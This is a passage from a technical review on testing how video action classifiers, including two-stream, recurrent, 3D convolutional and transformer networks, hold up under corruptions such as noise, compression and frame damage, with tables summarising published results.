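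Changes in colour and contrast mostly had little effect, as in the UCF101 results, but changing the contrast moved the flow of SPyNet, an early neural estimator, by 8.2 pixels. Gaussian noise moved FlowNet2's flow by 1.3 pixels, compared with 7.4 for RAFT, a widely used estimator from 2020, but FlowNet2 was the worst of the nine estimators under rain. An estimator that suits a dark indoor camera may therefore be a poor choice outdoors.

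Yi, Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on real driving footage, with five severity levels. Damage to fine detail usually harmed the flow more than a change in the picture's overall look did. Fog altered the pixel values much more than JPEG compression did, but changed RAFT's flow less than half as much. The edges that an estimator matches remain visible through thin fog, while strong compression can remove them.

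This pattern doesn't hold for every estimator, and the exceptions matter because two-stream classifiers often use older estimators. Rahaman and Rahman used Farnebäck's 2003 method. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues tried EpicFlow, from 2015, among other estimators with TSN. The table gives average shifts in pixels on the driving footage. The last row gives each estimator's error on clean frames, measured against the true flow.

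| | RAFT | EpicFlow | Farnebäck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| Saturation | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Fog | 3.2 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| JPEG compression | 7.6 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Shot noise | 9.3 | 26.2 | 5.5 |
| Spatter (drops on the lens) | 18.6 | 16.8 | 6.2 |
| Error on clean frames | 4.3 | 9.4 | 25.6 |

Low contrast was the mildest of these six corruptions for RAFT but the worst for Farnebäck's method. Farnebäck's flow on clean frames was already off by 25.6 pixels on average, so its small shifts under JPEG compression and shot noise don't show that the method works well. Under shot noise its flow shifted by 5.5 pixels while its average error fell by 1.3 pixels, so a shift does not necessarily mean that the flow got worse.

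H.264 compression is especially important to test for a street camera. In footage from a body-worn or hand-held viewpoint at 30 frames per second, compression at a fixed quality changed RAFT's flow estimates by 2.6 pixels, compared with 1.4 for Gaussian noise and 0.7 for fog. At 10 frames per second, where objects move further between frames, the change from compression doubled to 5.2 pixels.

### Flow error is not classification error

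Average flow error counts every pixel equally, but an error's effect on the predicted label can depend on where it occurs. An error of several pixels on an empty stretch of road may leave the label unchanged, while a much smaller one around a hand could change the predicted action.

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues tested how closely errors in optical flow are related to errors in action recognition. They fine-tuned a copy of TSN's flow stream for each of six flow estimators and compared each copy's accuracy on UCF101 with the estimator's error on two standard flow benchmarks. The relationship was weak, and the LDOF estimator gave the best recognition accuracy despite relatively large errors on both benchmarks.

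The link was stronger for the kinds of motion that matter for human actions. Recognition accuracy correlated at 0.89 with an estimator's performance on movements under 10 pixels, and at 0.72 with its performance within 10 pixels of a moving object's edge. But with only six estimators, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.3 to 0.99 for the first correlation and −0.2 to 0.97 for the second.

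They also trained two neural flow estimators to improve recognition accuracy instead of flow accuracy. With one, FlowNet, recognition accuracy rose from 56.86% to 59.41%, although its average flow error on a standard benchmark rose slightly, from 8.55 to 8.65 pixels. The flow changed most on people and along their outlines.

Flow errors caused by corruption may still reduce a classifier's accuracy. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for each flow estimator, so it could adapt to that estimator's usual mistakes. A classifier trained on clean video can't adapt this way when noise suddenly changes its input. Testers can use the flow benchmarks to choose which corruptions to try first, but they have to run the classifier to find out how many accuracy points it loses to a shift of 10 pixels.

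### When one stream corrects the other

Suppose a street camera records a fight and the network has to choose between three classes. In the first case below, poor light has damaged the colour frames but not the flow. In the second, the colour frames are usable but compression has damaged the flow.

| | Fight (correct) | Hug | Dance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: colour, damaged | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
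| Case 1: flow, sound | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Case 1: average | **0.50** | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Case 2: colour, sound | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Case 2: flow, damaged | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Case 2: average | 0.325 | **0.60** | 0.075 |

The damaged stream is wrong in both cases. In case 1 its confidence is low, so the undamaged stream determines the result. In case 2 its confidence is high enough to override the colour stream, which would have been right by itself.

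Let a be the colour stream's probability for the correct class minus its probability for a rival class, let b be the same difference for the flow stream, and let w be the weight on flow when colour has a weight of 1. The correct class beats that rival if

a + w × b > 0

With equal weights, case 1 gives −0.06 + 0.50 = 0.44 for fight against hug, and case 2 gives 0.30 − 0.85 = −0.55. When the sum is closer to zero, the weight can change the result. If a = 0.30 and b = −0.25, the correct class wins with w = 1 but loses with w = 1.5. A weight that works well on clean video may therefore give flow too much influence on noisy video. Rahaman and Rahman's network learned weights of 0.554 for colour and 0.446 for flow on UCF50, and fixed weights like these don't fall when one stream fails.

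Combining raw scores, as TSN does, also carries the risk that a few bad snippets can outweigh all the others, because raw scores, unlike probabilities, have no limit. Suppose there are two classes and 25 snippets. The correct class leads by 2 in raw score in 22 snippets, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Packet loss has ruined the other three, and the correct class trails by 16 in each. The leads and deficits add up to 44 − 48 = −4, so the network gets the video wrong. Averaging the probabilities would give the correct class about 78%, so the network would get it right. Real damage may not produce scores this extreme, but testers can check this in the scores of the damaged snippets.

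Averaging helps most when the streams fail on different videos. Recolouring leaves the optical flow largely intact, so a two-stream network will probably cope with it. Noise and compression affect both inputs, so the second stream may offer little protection.

### Sweeping each stream and then both

If the colour and flow streams merge only at the end, one perturbation sweep can measure the accuracy of each stream alone and of both combined. The tester saves both streams' scores for each video and calculates all three accuracies from them. On Mini Kinetics-C, the sweep takes 61 runs.

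The tester has to recompute the flow from the perturbed frames in every run. This step is easy to miss because Simonyan and Zisserman and Rahaman and Rahman both compute flow once, before training, and store it. If the test software loads stored flow from the clean videos, the flow stream will seem immune to every corruption. TSN needs 125 frame pairs per video for 25 snippets, so 61 runs over 10,000 videos require flow for about 76 million pairs. At the 0.06 seconds per pair that Simonyan and Zisserman reported in 2014, that would take 53 days on one graphics card. Newer hardware is much faster, but a tester may still have to use fewer snippets.

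The saved scores also allow the tester to combine clean colour with flow from corrupted frames, and the reverse. No camera would produce such a mixture, but it shows which stream is responsible for a loss. Suppose that shot noise gives these accuracies:

| | Flow from clean frames | Flow from noisy frames |
|---|---|---|
| Clean colour frames | 90% | 78% |
| Noisy colour frames | 82% | 61% |

Noise in the flow alone lowers accuracy by 12 points, and noise in the colour frames alone lowers it by 8. Noise in both lowers it by 29 points, more than the sum of 20, because neither stream can then correct the other. If the colour stream alone scores 66% on the noisy videos, adding flow lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the operator would do better to switch off the flow stream at night.

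A network that merges its streams early has no separate prediction for each stream to save, but the tester can still run each of the four combinations in the table as its own test. Replacing the flow with zeros to test colour alone would be unfair, because the network wasn't trained on such input. Training one network on colour and another on flow gives a better comparison.

Timing faults and camera movement need some extra care:

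- When a stream freezes, the repeated frames are identical, so their flow is zero everywhere. The colour stream still receives a normal picture. Freezing should therefore hurt the flow stream much more.
- Skipping every second frame roughly doubles each displacement. Rahaman and Rahman cut off displacements at 20 pixels, as TSN does, so an object that moves 12 pixels per frame would register as moving 20 instead of 24.
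- Subtracting the mean flow removes a sideways shift of the whole picture but not a rotation, because opposite sides of a rotating picture move in opposite directions and cancel out in the mean. A turn of 3 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 5 pixels. Wang and colleagues also tried a fuller correction, which estimates the camera's movement and removes it from the flow. The tester should test shifts and rotations separately and state which correction the network uses.

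If the flow stream is the weak one, the tester can repeat the tests with the worst corruptions using another flow estimator. The tester should first fine-tune the classifier on clean flow from the new estimator, as Sevilla-Lara and colleagues did, because unfamiliar flow could lower accuracy by itself. If the accuracy loss from corruption shrinks, replacing the estimator may be enough. If it stays the same with several estimators, the corrupted frames may no longer contain the detail the estimators need.

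## Testing recurrent convolutional networks

In a two-stream network, one damaged frame corrupts one colour image and a few flow fields. A recurrent convolutional network also carries a memory from frame to frame, so the damage can still affect its output when later frames are undamaged. The memory can also help, because it holds information from earlier, undamaged frames. Testing is needed to find out which effect is stronger.

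### Two ways to add a memory

Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, introduced the LRCN design. It runs the same image network on every frame and passes the resulting features, in order, to an LSTM. For each frame, the LSTM takes the features x, its own previous output h′ and its previous memory c′, and calculates:

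i = σ(W_i x + U_i h′ + b_i)

f = σ(W_f x + U_f h′ + b_f)

o = σ(W_o x + U_o h′ + b_o)

g = tanh(W_g x + U_g h′ + b_g)

c = f × c′ + i × g

h = o × tanh(c)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. W, U and b are learned weights, and × multiplies two lists entry by entry. The input gate i controls how much of the new content g enters the memory, the forget gate f controls how much of the old memory remains, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory reaches the output h.

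LRCN predicts a label at every frame. To label a 16-frame clip, Donahue and colleagues averaged the 16 sets of probabilities. They compared this with averaging the predictions of an image network run on each frame separately. On UCF101, LRCN's memory raised accuracy from 67.37% to 68.20% with colour frames, and from 74.37% to 77.28% with optical flow. A sweep of LRCN on colour frames from UCF101 would therefore mostly test the image network. But the effect of the memory varied widely between classes. It raised accuracy by 41 points for hitting a punching bag and lowered it by 15 for knitting, so results for each class are more informative here than the average.

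Because LRCN reduces each frame to a plain list of features, its memory has no map of where things are. ConvLSTM keeps one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, designed it to forecast rainfall from radar maps. They replaced the multiplications by W and U with convolutions, so x, h and c are all grids with rows and columns, and each position in the memory depends on its neighbourhood in the new frame and in the previous output. (Their gates also take the memory c as a direct input. Courtney and Sreenivas (2019), in *Learning from Videos with Deep Convolutional LSTM Networks*, leave this out, which gives the six equations above with convolutions in them.)

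The size of the filter on h′ determines how fast information can travel across the grid. A 5 × 5 filter lets it move two positions per frame in any direction, while a 1 × 1 filter keeps it in place. In tests on videos of bouncing digits, Shi and colleagues found that networks with 1 × 1 filters predicted the next frames much less accurately, because they could hardly follow movement. But a filter wide enough to follow a moving object also lets damage spread from a smear in one corner of the grid to positions that never received a damaged pixel.

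A network built entirely from ConvLSTM layers has a memory in every layer. Courtney and Sreenivas point out that each layer can therefore draw on all earlier frames. In a 3D convolutional network with filters three frames long, the first layer covers three frames and the second covers five, so damage to one frame stays local in the early layers. In the ConvLSTM network, the damage can remain in the first layer's memory until the end of the clip.

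### One damaged frame in the memory

Each memory cell in an LSTM holds a single number. As *Beyond Short Snippets* (2015) explains, the forget gate can shrink that number or erase it. Suppose one cell stores evidence of a fight and has settled at 1.00. An ordinary frame gives f = 0.9, i = 0.5 and g = 0.2, so the cell stays at 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.00. Then a frame arrives full of compression blocks, and g becomes −0.9. The result depends on the gates:

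| Gates at the damaged frame | f | i | Memory at that frame | Memory ten ordinary frames later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate open | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Input gate almost closed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Both gates almost closed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the network's gates keep the damage out of its memory. In the third, they also keep most of the damage out, but the network deletes what it had stored, which leaves the memory in a worse state than in the first row. The network calculates both gates from the damaged frame, and a network trained only on clean video has had no chance to learn which gates to close when a frame is corrupted.

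After the damaged frame, the error is multiplied by f with each new frame. After ten frames, 0.1% of it is left with f = 0.5, 35% with f = 0.9, and 90% with f = 0.99. Actual recovery can be faster or slower because the damaged output h also feeds into the next frame's gates. A closed output gate can hide the error for a few frames without removing it from the memory.

The effect of damage also depends on which frame is damaged. If the clip's label comes from averaging 16 predictions, damage to the first frame can affect all 16, while damage to the last frame can affect only one. A network that uses only its final output is more vulnerable to damage in late frames, because the effect of an early error can fade before the clip ends.

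Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, showed that damage to one frame can persist in a recurrent network's memory and change its labels. On UCF101, they altered the network's label for more than half of the videos by changing a single frame out of 40. The effect weakened over time, and in some clips the last frames got their correct labels back. Networks with longer memories were easier to fool. The changes were computed to mislead the network, so a random fault of the same size would probably do much less harm. The experiment did not measure how often ordinary damage persists in this way.

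The same equations suggest how other perturbations will behave:

- Noise that differs in every frame partly cancels out in the memory. If a cell keeps a running average, c = f × c′ + (1 − f) × g, independent noise in g falls to √((1 − f)/(1 + f)) of its strength, or 23% with f = 0.9.
- A frozen picture feeds the same frame into the memory again and again. With f = 0.9, a half-second freeze at 30 frames per second leaves 21% of what the cell held before.
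- The memory fades per frame, not per second. With f = 0.9, a cell keeps 4% of its content after one second at 30 frames per second and 35% after one second at 10. Lowering the frame rate therefore changes how far back the memory reaches.

### Moving dots and digits

The most detailed comparison of ConvLSTM with other designs covers changes in appearance rather than noise or compression. Broomé and colleagues trained a ConvLSTM network, a 3D convolutional network and a TimeSformer from scratch, so that none could benefit from earlier training on images or other videos.

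The first dataset, Temporal Shape, contains 20-frame clips in which a small object moves along a circle, line, arc, spiral or rectangle. The label is the shape of the path, which no single frame reveals. The dataset has four versions. Three have a black background, and the object is a dot 2 pixels wide, a dot 5 pixels wide or a handwritten digit. The fourth puts the digit on a background of cloudy noise. The object's appearance is unrelated to the label, so a network can't succeed by recognising the object.

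Broomé and colleagues trained each design on 4,000 clips of one version and tested it on the others. They repeated this for ten network sizes and five random seeds, or 50 runs per design. When they trained on the small dot, the 3D network was generally the most accurate on new clips of that dot and on the larger one. On digits, ConvLSTM and TimeSformer lost less of their accuracy than the 3D network did, and ConvLSTM became more accurate than it. No design performed well on digits on a noisy background.

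When the models were trained on the noisy background, however, TimeSformer was the most robust on the other versions. Broomé and colleagues suggest that attention let it ignore the noise and follow the path. The result fits that explanation, but they didn't test it separately.

The networks had the same number of layers but different sizes. At the largest setting, the 3D network had about 157,000 parameters (learned weights), ConvLSTM had 433,000 and the standard TimeSformer had 9 million. As the networks grew, TimeSformer and the 3D network kept more of their accuracy on the larger dot, but all three designs kept very little on digits with a noisy background. A tester who changed the appearance only slightly could therefore wrongly conclude that bigger networks are more robust.

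### Divers without the pool and the pool without divers

The second experiment used real footage from Diving48. Broomé and colleagues trained the models on the original clips and edited only the test clips, in three ways. In S1, they kept the outline of the diver and blurred everything else. In S2, they kept a rectangle around the diver and blurred the rest. In T (for texture), they covered that rectangle with a plain colour and left the background unchanged.

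Editing the clips required finding the diver in every frame. Existing software often failed to recognise an upside-down diver as a person and sometimes picked out spectators instead. Broomé and colleagues therefore labelled 303 frames by hand and used them to retrain a segmentation network, which separates an object from its surroundings. The outlines in S1 still sometimes lack an arm or a foot, but the rectangles in S2 were satisfactory in all 100 clips they inspected.

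The clearest comparison is between a ConvLSTM network and a 3D network with the same clean accuracy, 50.07%. On S1, the robustness ratio (the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps) was 0.232 for ConvLSTM and 0.234 for the 3D network, so both classified about 12% of the clips correctly. On T, ConvLSTM's ratio was 0.136 (6.8% accuracy) and the 3D network's was 0.191 (9.6% accuracy).

Low accuracy on T is good because the diver has been removed. The label describes only the dive, so a network that still predicts it correctly has either guessed, which is right 2.1% of the time, or linked the label to something in the pool, a link that may fail at another pool. The two networks are a real example of models that score the same on clean video because the different cues they rely on happen to occur together there.

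Diving48 has about 2,000 test clips, so the 2.8-point difference on T has a standard error of about 0.9 points and is unlikely to be due to the choice of clips. But the published result does not include an estimate of how much the difference would vary if both networks were retrained.

The other comparisons help show how stable the result is. Broomé and colleagues saved networks when they reached a chosen clean accuracy. They did this first for networks with the same arrangement of layers, then for networks with about 14 million parameters each. Each cell below gives the share kept by ConvLSTM, then by the 3D network.

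| What the two networks had in common | Clean accuracy | S1: diver's outline | S2: rectangle around diver | T: background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers of 128 units | 30% | 0.247 / 0.253 | 0.281 / 0.245 | 0.238 / 0.257 |
| Four layers of 128 units | 35% | 0.217 / 0.230 | 0.271 / 0.233 | 0.199 / 0.243 |
| Four layers of 128 units | 38.3% | 0.279 / 0.219 | 0.308 / 0.219 | 0.187 / 0.237 |
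| Clean accuracy only | 50.07% | 0.232 / 0.234 | 0.248 / 0.242 | 0.136 / 0.191 |
| About 14 million parameters | 30% | 0.245 / 0.297 | 0.279 / 0.316 | 0.238 / 0.244 |
| About 14 million parameters | 35% | 0.216 / 0.279 | 0.270 / 0.303 | 0.199 / 0.216 |
| About 14 million parameters | 40% | 0.183 / 0.259 | 0.224 / 0.263 | 0.142 / 0.191 |
| About 14 million parameters | 45% | 0.219 / 0.267 | 0.245 / 0.258 | 0.143 / 0.190 |

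ConvLSTM kept less of its accuracy than the 3D network on background-only clips in all eight comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because they all used the same ConvLSTM design and its figures at 30% and 35% clean accuracy are almost identical in both groups. The gap is small at 30% clean accuracy when the networks have the same number of parameters, but it is about 0.05 in each of the three comparisons at 40% or above.

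When both networks had about 14 million parameters, the 3D network kept more of its accuracy than ConvLSTM on S1 and S2, where the diver is visible, at every level of clean accuracy. Broomé and colleagues conclude that it was the most robust of the three designs in this group. In the comparison at 50.07%, the 3D network had 23.3 million parameters and ConvLSTM had 14.3 million, so part of the difference on T could come from size. Size can't be the only cause, because the 3D network in the first group had 10.6 million parameters and still did better with the diver hidden than with the background blurred.

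The S1 figures also vary a lot between versions of the same network. ConvLSTM's figure was 0.217 at 35% clean accuracy, 0.279 at 38.3% and 0.183 at 40%. A difference of a few hundredths between designs on S1 is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust, and the near-tie at 50.07% may be partly due to chance.

TimeSformer is missing from the three comparisons at 40% clean accuracy or above because Broomé and colleagues couldn't train it beyond 39.7%. With 85 million parameters and 30% clean accuracy, it kept 0.198 of its clean accuracy on S1 and 0.250 on T, so it too did better without the diver. With about 14 million parameters, it kept 0.211 on S1 and 0.182 on T. A low figure on T is only encouraging if the figure on S1 is higher, because a network that fails on every edited clip will also score low on T.

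#### What the diving test leaves open

None of the networks were pretrained, although most classifiers in use start from weights learned on a large dataset. Pretrained models had reached about 80% on Diving48 by the time of the study, and Broomé and colleagues say that a pretrained TimeSformer would have done better than theirs. They leave open whether pretraining would make it rely less or more on backgrounds.

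Both networks in the main comparison lost more than three quarters of their accuracy on S1, so neither is robust to it. Some of that loss may have causes other than the missing background. A sharp outline against a blur looks unlike any training clip, and a missing foot can hide the position of the legs. Testing human viewers on the edited clips could show how much of the dive remains recognisable.

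The background-only clips may also contain more information than Broomé and colleagues intended. The covering rectangle follows the diver from frame to frame, so it still shows the path of the dive, and it is probably longer when the diver is stretched than when the diver is tucked. A network could get some labels right from the rectangle alone. A tester could remove this cue by covering the whole path of the dive with the same rectangle in every frame.

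Even the unedited Diving48 test set is easier than it should be, because its clips can come from the same competition venues as the training clips. Broomé and colleagues object that nobody can tell, as a result, how well a model recognises dives at a new venue.

Each Diving48 label combines a takeoff, a number of somersaults, a number of twists and a body position, so a wrong label can still be partly right. For 20 clips from four classes, 57% of the attributes in ConvLSTM's wrong labels were correct (43 of 76), compared with 44% for the 3D network and 33% for TimeSformer. This suggests that ConvLSTM had learned more about the dives themselves, but 20 clips are too few to be sure.

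Broomé and colleagues suggest that recurrence helps because the network has to register every frame in turn and reuses the same weights each time, which leaves it less capacity to memorise backgrounds. The lower figures on T support the idea that ConvLSTM relies less on the background, but they don't show that it performs better when the background changes, which matters more for a camera at a new site. On S1, which tests this, the 3D network did equally well or better in most comparisons.

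### Which frames and regions the networks rely on

An earlier study, *Interpreting video features* (Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues, 2020), examined the same two designs without changing the background. It trained I3D and a ConvLSTM network on SSv2 and searched for the frames that mattered most to each prediction. The search method adjusts which frames of a clip it freezes, aiming to lower the network's score as much as possible while freezing as few frames as it can.

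I3D depended on shorter moments than ConvLSTM did. The search froze an average of 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for ConvLSTM. In one clip of two objects passing each other, freezing cut I3D's score for its predicted class from 0.999 to 0.002, but ConvLSTM's only from 0.788 to 0.392. A short freeze may therefore have little effect on I3D unless it hits the frames I3D relies on, in which case the effect could be large. ConvLSTM's evidence is spread over more of the clip, so a short freeze should matter less wherever it falls.

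Mänttäri and colleagues used Grad-CAM to map the regions of each frame that contribute most to the score. I3D usually had one or two such regions per frame, close to the centre. ConvLSTM had 3.6 on average, further from the centre and often on the hands and the separate objects. Raindrops on the lens might therefore affect the two networks differently, depending on where the drops are.

The networks in these comparisons were less evenly matched than in the diving test. I3D had 12.5 million parameters and ConvLSTM 1.3 million. I3D also performed much better, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false detections) of 0.43 against 0.23. Mänttäri and colleagues therefore compared the networks only on 11 classes where their F1 scores were closer, although gaps of 0.1 or more remained in several. The longer freezes for ConvLSTM could also mean that its score was harder to lower through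 the search.

The region counts depend partly on the network's architecture. On KTH, a small dataset of six simple actions such as walking and clapping, Mänttäri and colleagues used a ConvLSTM with two layers instead of three, and its average rose from 3.6 to 32.6 regions per frame, while I3D's hardly changed. The finding about time was more consistent, since the search again froze fewer frames for I3D (10.6 of 32, against 15.2 for the ConvLSTM).

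LRCN-style networks may also need a larger part of the video than R(2+1)D does. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020) searched for the smallest regions that preserve a prediction, and kept 2% to 20% of the video for R(2+1)D and 5% to 30% for an LSTM on top of an image network. The paper suggests that when too little of a frame remains, the image network's features drop close to zero and add almost nothing to the LSTM's memory.

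### Corruption tests of recurrent and state-space models

Yi and colleagues included no recurrent network among their eight models. A limited literature search found no corruption sweep of an LRCN or ConvLSTM action classifier, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

*Spatiality-Frequency Domain Video Forgery Detection System* (2026) added five levels of Gaussian noise to the input of networks that detect manipulated video. A basic convolutional network with an LSTM lost a great deal of accuracy. An LSTM version with ResNet-50 as the image network lost less, and it beat a version with a simpler recurrent unit at most noise levels. Two transformer-based models were the most stable. Since the first two networks both used an LSTM, the large difference between them probably comes from the image network. Noise can hide the faint traces of a forgery while leaving an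 action easy to recognise, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to how much accuracy an action classifier would lose.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) measured the worst case for an image network with an LSTM on UCF101. For a given clip, they looked for the smallest change in optical flow that gives the clip a different label, and called the size of that change the maximum safe radius. Because the number of possible changes is infinite, they searched a grid of them and calculated upper and lower bounds on the radius. Any altered clip with a new label gives an upper bound, and no change smaller than the lower bound can alter the label. The guarantee is useful against an attacker, but it doesn't estimate accuracy under ordinary faults, which are much larger than the smallest harmful change.

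State-space models, a newer design, also carry a state through a sequence, but they update it by a linear rule. This lets them process a long sequence in parallel during training, which an LSTM can't do. In both designs, damage from perturbed input can stay in the state.

Robustness tests of these models on video are also scarce. *CAM-VFD* (2026) tested DeMamba, a state-space detector of AI-generated video, on compressed, noisy and blurred clips. At an H.264 constant rate factor of 32, DeMamba correctly classified 69.0% of clips from one video generator and 80.2% from another, compared with 83.9% and 91.6% for the paper's own detector. This task again depends on faint traces, and the two detectors differ in more than their use of a state. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) covers a wider range of faults, including missing and shuffled patches, but only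 on still images. The state passes from patch to patch within one image, so the results can't show what happens when good frames follow a bad one.

### Adding the memory to a sweep

An ordinary perturbation sweep works on a recurrent network without changes, but it doesn't show whether errors come from the memory or the image network. Donahue and colleagues' comparison with single frames can help separate the two. The tester trains a second classifier with the same image network but no memory, and averages its predictions over the frames. Suppose the recurrent network scores 60% on clean video and 48% under packet loss, and the version without memory scores 58% and 50%. The memory then raises accuracy by two points on clean video and lowers it by two under packet loss.

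Most sweeps damage the whole clip, so the network's memory has no clean frames on which to recover. To measure recovery, the tester can damage two or three frames at the start, middle or end of otherwise clean clips and save the network's prediction at every frame. Comparing these predictions with those for the undamaged clip shows how many frames pass before the two agree again. If a network recovers within three frames, an isolated lost packet should matter little, as long as the codec doesn't spread the damage further. If it takes 20 frames, damage to a keyframe every two seconds could make its predictions wrong for a third of the time.

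The test also has to carry over or reset the memory as the system does in use. Donahue and colleagues started each 16-frame clip with an empty memory, so no error could last beyond the clip. A live camera system might keep its memory for hours to avoid repeating work. In that case, the tester should use long recordings with occasional faults, because short clips can't show whether an error would outlast them. If recovery is slow, emptying the memory every few seconds limits the damage but also discards useful evidence. The tester can run the same recordings with several reset intervals to find which one gives the best accuracy.

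## Comparing factorised convolutions, full 3D convolutions and transformers

The networks in this section process a whole clip at once, so a damaged frame affects only the clips that contain it, whereas in a recurrent network it can affect all later output. A full 3D convolution combines information across space and time in a single step, a factorised convolution uses one step for space and another for time, and a transformer uses attention. Transformers rank first on average in both main corruption benchmarks for video classifiers. But the models in those benchmarks also differ in size, training and input, and any of these differences could explain part of the lead.

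### One 3D filter or two smaller ones

A 3 × 3 × 3 filter covers three frames, three rows and three columns. At each position, it multiplies the 27 values in every input channel by learned weights and adds up the results. A layer with 64 input channels and 64 such filters has 64 × 64 × 27 = 110,592 weights.

The factorised version first applies 3 × 3 filters to each frame separately, which produces M intermediate channels. It then applies filters that combine three neighbouring frames at the same spatial position. With M = 64, it would have 64 × 64 × 9 + 64 × 64 × 3 = 49,152 weights, less than half as many as the full layer, so a test comparing them would vary size as well as design.

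Tran, Wang and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, introduced R(2+1)D and avoided this problem by adjusting M. For filters that cover t frames and d × d pixels, the two layers have these numbers of weights:

full 3D: t × d² × N_in × N_out

factorised: M × (d² × N_in + t × N_out)

Setting them equal and rounding down gives

M = ⌊ t × d² × N_in × N_out / (d² × N_in + t × N_out) ⌋

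With t = d = 3 and 64 channels in and out, M = 110,592 / 768 = 144. The spatial filters have 82,944 weights and the temporal filters 27,648, for a total of 110,592.

A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, follows each convolution, so the factorised layer has an extra one between its two steps. This lets the layer compute functions that a single 3D filter can't. Without the extra ReLU, the two steps would amount to a single linear filter, and reproducing every possible full layer of this size would take 192 intermediate channels rather than 144.

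Tran and colleagues compared R(2+1)D with a 3D ResNet that had the same number of layers and parameters. R(2+1)D made fewer errors on both the training and the test videos, and the gap in training error was larger with 34 layers than with 18. They concluded that factorised networks are easier to train.

The extra ReLU could also make noise harder to remove. Suppose noise adds a random amount to a spatial filter's output in each of three frames, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A full 3D filter that averages the frames reduces the standard deviation to 0.58 and leaves the mean at 0. In a factorised layer, the ReLU removes the negative values before the averaging, so the remaining noise has a mean of 0.40, which averaging doesn't remove. This applies only where the clean output is close to zero. Where it is strongly positive, the ReLU rarely changes the output, so the two layers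 respond to noise in much the same way.

### S3D and I3D

S3D, which uses factorised convolutions, and I3D, which uses full 3D convolutions, are the most closely matched pair in the corruption benchmarks. Yi and colleagues trained both on clean 32-frame clips with an Inception-V1 backbone.

| Accuracy (%) | S3D, Mini Kinetics-C | I3D, Mini Kinetics-C | S3D, Mini SSV2-C | I3D, Mini SSV2-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
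| Clean | 69.4 | 70.5 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| Shot noise | 50.8 | 56.1 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Rain | 51.5 | 50.5 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Fog | 47.6 | 45.8 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Contrast | 46.4 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 46.3 |
| Compression at a set quality | 59.1 | 60.8 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| Retained share, all 12 corruptions, printed | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| Retained share, recalculated | 82.0 | 81.8 | 77.7 | 78.9 |

On average, the two networks are almost equally robust. Their printed retained shares differ by 0.2 points on Mini Kinetics-C and 0.1 points on Mini SSV2-C, although I3D leads by 1.2 points on Mini SSV2-C in the recalculated shares.

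The exception is shot noise, under which I3D was more accurate by 5.3 points on the Kinetics videos and 3.4 on the SSv2 videos, far more than the choice of test videos could explain. Over the other 11 corruptions, I3D's lead averaged only 0.3 points on Kinetics and 0.7 on SSv2. The extra ReLU would produce a larger lead under noise, but Yi and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Another possible explanation is network size. S3D's designers replaced many of I3D's filters with ones that need less computation, so the two networks aren't matched in size as R(2+1)D and its 3D counterpart are.

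The comparison uses one backbone and one trained network of each design, so it can't show how factorisation usually affects robustness. Retraining could easily reverse a difference of 0.2 points. The result is still enough to rule out the claim that factorising a network always makes it much less robust.

R(2+1)D would make a better test, but a short search of the literature found no study that tested it on a range of corruptions. *VCR-Bench* does include it among 19 models tested with deliberate attacks on 100 Kinetics-400 videos. R(2+1)D had the lowest clean accuracy (47%) and was the easiest to fool, with 77% of attacks succeeding. But the success rate was only 55% against TSM, another convolutional network, and 66% against TimeSformer, a transformer, so the type of architecture predicted little even for deliberate attacks.

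### How attention handles space and time

A transformer uses self-attention instead of fixed filters. For each token, self-attention scores how relevant every other token is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and updates the token with the weighted average. Eight frames of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into 16 × 16 patches, give 8 × 196 = 1,568 tokens. Comparing every token with every other would take about 2.5 million comparisons per layer.

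TimeSformer reduces the number of comparisons with divided space-time attention. Each token attends first to the tokens at the same position in all eight frames, then to the 196 tokens in its own frame. This takes 204 comparisons per token, instead of the 1,568 needed to attend to the whole clip at once. The method resembles a factorised convolution, but its temporal attention reaches all eight frames in one step, while a temporal filter three frames long reaches only the neighbouring frames. MViT, the other transformer in the older tests, saves computation by pooling neighbouring tokens.

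A transformer's attention weights depend on the content, so it could learn to give a ruined frame little weight. But noise can also disturb the weights. *RobustFormer* argues that noise raises the scores of unrelated tokens, which match by chance, and lowers the scores of related ones. We therefore can't tell from the design alone whether attention makes a classifier more robust.

### Results on Kinetics400-P

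Schiappa and colleagues tested four convolutional networks and two transformers on Kinetics400-P. The table gives the percentage of clean accuracy that each model kept, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Model | Noise | Blur | Timing | Compression | Camera motion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet (R3D) | 61 | 70 | 97 | 88 | 85 | 80 |
| I3D | 61 | 72 | 96 | 87 | 85 | 80 |
| SlowFast | 53 | 73 | 93 | 89 | 81 | 78 |
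| X3D | 62 | 75 | 94 | 86 | 84 | 80 |
| TimeSformer | 84 | 79 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 88 |
| MViT | 91 | 82 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 91 |

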